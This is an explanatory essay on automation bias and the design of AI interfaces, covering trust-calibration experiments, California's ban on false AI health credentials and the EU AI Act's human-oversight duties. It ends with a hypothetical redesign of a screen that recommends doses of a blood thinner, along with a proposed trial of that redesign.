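A more specific warning can explain how a system goes wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 418 people in the UK, who saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions for signs of melanoma. One group learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's answer. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

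Compared with giving people no examples, the warning had some effect on how they rated individual predictions, but the effect was inconsistent. The warning had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. Participants made no decisions about the lesions, so the study cannot show whether the warning would have changed what they accepted.

Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. They measured calibration as the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance. For case-by-case trust, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction for about 3%. But the AI's performance figures differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. In the ratings themselves, the set accounted for about 6% of the variation and the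 introduction added about 5%. Participants never learned which predictions were right, which may be why their trust did not become better calibrated as they went along.

Showing a system's confidence in each answer is more useful than describing its limits in general, because it gives people a reason to treat two answers differently. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people judge whether 40 Americans earned more than $80,000 a year. Some worked alone, and others saw predictions from an AI that was right on 32 of the 40. Depending on the group, they saw each prediction alone or with the AI's overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy on similar people. Everyone found out after each answer whether it was right.

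People working alone got 78% right, and the AI alone got 80%. People who saw only the AI's prediction got 79%. The group that saw the AI's confidence got 82.5%, and the group that saw its accuracy on similar people got 81.5%, so both did better than people or the AI alone.

Behzad and colleagues deliberately made the AI's confidence misleading on four of its eight mistakes. The table gives rough acceptance rates, calculated from their statistical models for a 37-year-old with about average performance in the practice round.

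| AI's prediction | Prediction only | With its confidence | With its accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong, with low confidence | 63% | 51% | 49% |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 84% | 94% | 91% |

Confidence figures helped people reject wrong predictions when the AI's confidence was low, but led them to accept more wrong predictions when it was high. These effects nearly cancelled out, so people accepted about as many wrong predictions as they did without the figures. Their scores improved mainly because they accepted more correct predictions. Adding confidence figures might therefore not stop people from following bad advice, but it is still useful if it leads them to follow more good advice.

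Whether showing confidence figures helps people depends heavily on how often the system is confidently wrong. The figures would have protected people well if all eight mistakes had come with low confidence, but would have done harm if all eight had come with high confidence. Before showing confidence to users, a developer needs to check that answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time on the kind of cases those users will see. Simply telling people that the AI was 80% accurate made them accept more of its predictions but barely improved their scores.

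### Removing titles that nobody earned

Removing a misleading title or picture is the measure closest to Cummings's conclusion, because it acts on the second premise, that people take interfaces to be authorities. California's Assembly Bill 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes some of this compulsory. It extends the state's existing bans on falsely claiming a health licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their advertising and products may not use terms, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed person is providing the care or advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the rule.

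The law names terms, letters and phrases, so a chatbot that signs itself "M.D." is an easy case. Landrum's "AI nurse" is harder, because its name shows that it is not a person but may still imply a nurse's qualifications. The smiling doctor in Pak's diabetes app is harder still, because it is unclear whether the law would cover a picture with no words. The law would presumably not cover a confident tone, although expressions of confidence and doubt have the best experimental evidence of an effect on behaviour.

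The law may do little to change how often people follow bad advice, since the experiments found only small effects from titles and pictures. But even a small effect is enough to justify banning false credentials, because they give users no useful information that a ban would take away.

Designers should remove cues of authority that are unrelated to a system's reliability, but keep real evidence of its quality. For example, if a hospital has tested a program on 20,000 of its own patients, removing that fact from the screen would make the program seem less authoritative, but it would also leave doctors less able to judge it.

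### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

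These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have covered the Patriot or a missile-planning tool.

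Awareness of overreliance is probably the weakest of these requirements. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when some of the recommendations were wrong. Overseers can know that people rely too much on computers without knowing which recommendations are wrong. The duty to make output interpretable could help more if developers meet it by showing the data behind each recommendation. Article 14 sets no test of whether overseers catch errors, so a developer might try to satisfy it with a warning and an override button that nobody uses.

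### The dog in the missile-planning tool

Cummings worried that the cartoon dog in her military example could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. She considered whether the dog might relieve some of the job's intense stress, but said that making the task seem more fun was the wrong way to do it.

She offered no experiment to show how the dog affects planners. A planner who finds the software playful may take less care over who else is near the target, but a calmer planner may take more. Or the dog may have no effect, because people stop noticing it after the first day.

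The example also conflicts with the rest of her argument, because a cartoon dog makes a program look less like an authority. Her objection concerns emotional distance, the other kind of moral buffer, and a designer who follows her advice on distance could violate her advice on authority. A solemn screen with a military crest, for instance, might make planners more conscious of death but also more inclined to trust the computer's choice of target.

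An experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could give officers the same simulated mission, in which a school appears on the map only if they zoom in. Some officers would see the dog as the help button, and others would see a plain question mark. The researchers would record how many officers found the school, how many changed the plan, and how responsible they privately felt for the casualties.

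Designers can remove the cartoon dog without waiting for the result, since a question mark button would work just as well. Many people would also think it disrespectful to plan someone's death with a cartoon, even if the planning were flawless. This may explain Cummings's discomfort with the dog better than any prediction about how planners would behave.

### When people should obey at once

Weakening a machine's authority can make people ignore it when it is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment that gives this objection some support. In it, 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures, with advice from a language model. The experiment directly compared three measures: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in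 at least some versions of the task, but in general none made people better at relying on the model when they should. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

In a few situations, people should follow the advice without stopping to evaluate it. When a collision-avoidance system gives pilots an instruction, for example, they have only seconds to act and both crews need to comply. Since the Überlingen collision, international rules have required pilots to follow the system even if a controller says otherwise. A loud voice saying "climb" is good design in this case, and a forcing function or a list of caveats would be dangerous.

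Urgency alone does not justify a command display. Bragg and colleagues suggest that command displays may be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even at the risk of a wrong action. Their own figures are evidence against using one with an aid that is wrong 30% of the time, since pilots would apparently have stalled less often with no aid. A command display is justified only if obeying it immediately leads to better results than what the user could otherwise do in the time available. Developers have to establish this beforehand because the user will not have time to.

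Designers should also use an authoritative interface only for the function that justifies it. If a cockpit system uses the same voice to order a climb and to suggest a more fuel-efficient altitude, the pilot may give the suggestion too much weight or learn to ignore the voice. Designers could reserve commands, alarms and red text for instructions that people should obey without checking, and present everything else as information.

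### Redesigning a screen that recommends a dose

A hypothetical example is a hospital program that recommends doses of enoxaparin, a blood thinner. The usual dose for treating a clot is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, or once a day if the patient's kidneys are working very poorly. Too much can cause fatal bleeding, and too little can leave the clot untreated.

A woman who weighs 60 kilograms (132 pounds) arrives with a clot in her leg, and somebody types 132 into the kilograms box. The screen shows a photograph of a person in a white coat, the title "AI Clinical Pharmacist" and the words "Give 132 mg every 12 hours" above a large green button. A warning that the program can make mistakes appears in small print. To give a different dose, a doctor has to open another page and write a reason.

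| Change | Error it targets |
|---|---|
| Remove the photograph and call the program a dose calculator | Accepting a dose because its source looks qualified |
| Ask for the doctor's own dose before showing the program's | Accepting a dose without forming a view of it |
| Show "132 kg × 1 mg/kg" beside earlier weights, such as 61 kg in March | Missing a wrong weight |
| Replace the small print with specific warnings, such as "kidney test is four days old" | Following a dose based on old data |
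| List what the program has not checked, such as medicines taken at home | Taking the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no danger |
| Make accepting and changing the dose equally quick, with a one-click reason for each | Accepting a doubtful dose to avoid paperwork |

Showing the weight used to calculate the dose is likely to help most, because the doctor can see at a glance that her patient does not weigh 132 kilograms. The program could also withhold its recommendation until somebody confirms a weight that has doubled since March. This check cannot catch every mistake. If somebody types 75 instead of 57, the number looks ordinary, and only a person who can see the patient is likely to question it.

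The list of unchecked items helps prevent an omission error. If the woman takes another blood thinner at home and the program has no record of it, the program will not show an alert. A doctor who reads "home medicines not checked" has a reason to ask her what she takes.

Asking for the doctor's dose first is the most irritating change, and the hospital should drop it if its benefits don't justify the time it takes. It suits enoxaparin because doctors know the dosing rule and can calculate the dose in their heads. But for a drug that a patient needs within seconds, such as adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, the screen should show the standard dose immediately.

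To test the redesign, the hospital could randomly assign 300 doctors to three groups of 100. One group would use the old screen, one the old screen without the photograph and title, and one the new screen. Each doctor would treat 30 simulated patients. The program's advice would be wrong for three of them, once because of a weight in pounds, once because of an old kidney test and once because of a medicine taken at home. Some of the correct recommendations should look odd, such as 132 milligrams for a man who really weighs 132 kilograms. Otherwise, doctors could score well by rejecting anything unusual.

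The researchers would count rejections of wrong doses separately from rejections of right ones. They would also record the dose each doctor finally chose, since a doctor can reject a wrong dose and replace it with another wrong one.

The more harm it does to reject a right dose, the fewer extra rejections are acceptable. Suppose that 2% of recommendations are wrong in real use, and that the new screen raises the rejection of wrong doses from 40% to 60%. In 1,000 recommendations, doctors would catch four more wrong doses. If they also rejected three percentage points more of the 980 right doses, about 29 patients would get a delayed or less suitable dose. If each of those did a tenth as much harm as an uncaught wrong dose, together they would do as much harm as about three wrong doses, and the new screen would be slightly better than the old one. The benefit would disappear if rejections of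 right doses rose by just over four points. If rejecting a right dose did as much harm as accepting a wrong one, a rise of half a point would be enough to cancel the benefit.

Groups of 100 should be large enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the rejection of wrong doses. If doctors accepted about 95% of right doses with either screen, the trial could probably also rule out a fall of more than three points in that rate. But one wrong dose in ten is far more than doctors would see at work, and those who catch the first may look out for more. The hospital can't plant wrong doses for real patients, so after the simulation it would have to introduce the screen on some wards before others and have pharmacists review the doses without knowing which screen the doctor had used.

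The group whose screen had only the photograph and title removed would test Cummings's advice on its own, because that screen would give the same doses and information as the old one. If those doctors caught no more wrong doses than doctors using the old screen, the hospital should still remove the photograph, but it shouldn't count that as a safety measure.
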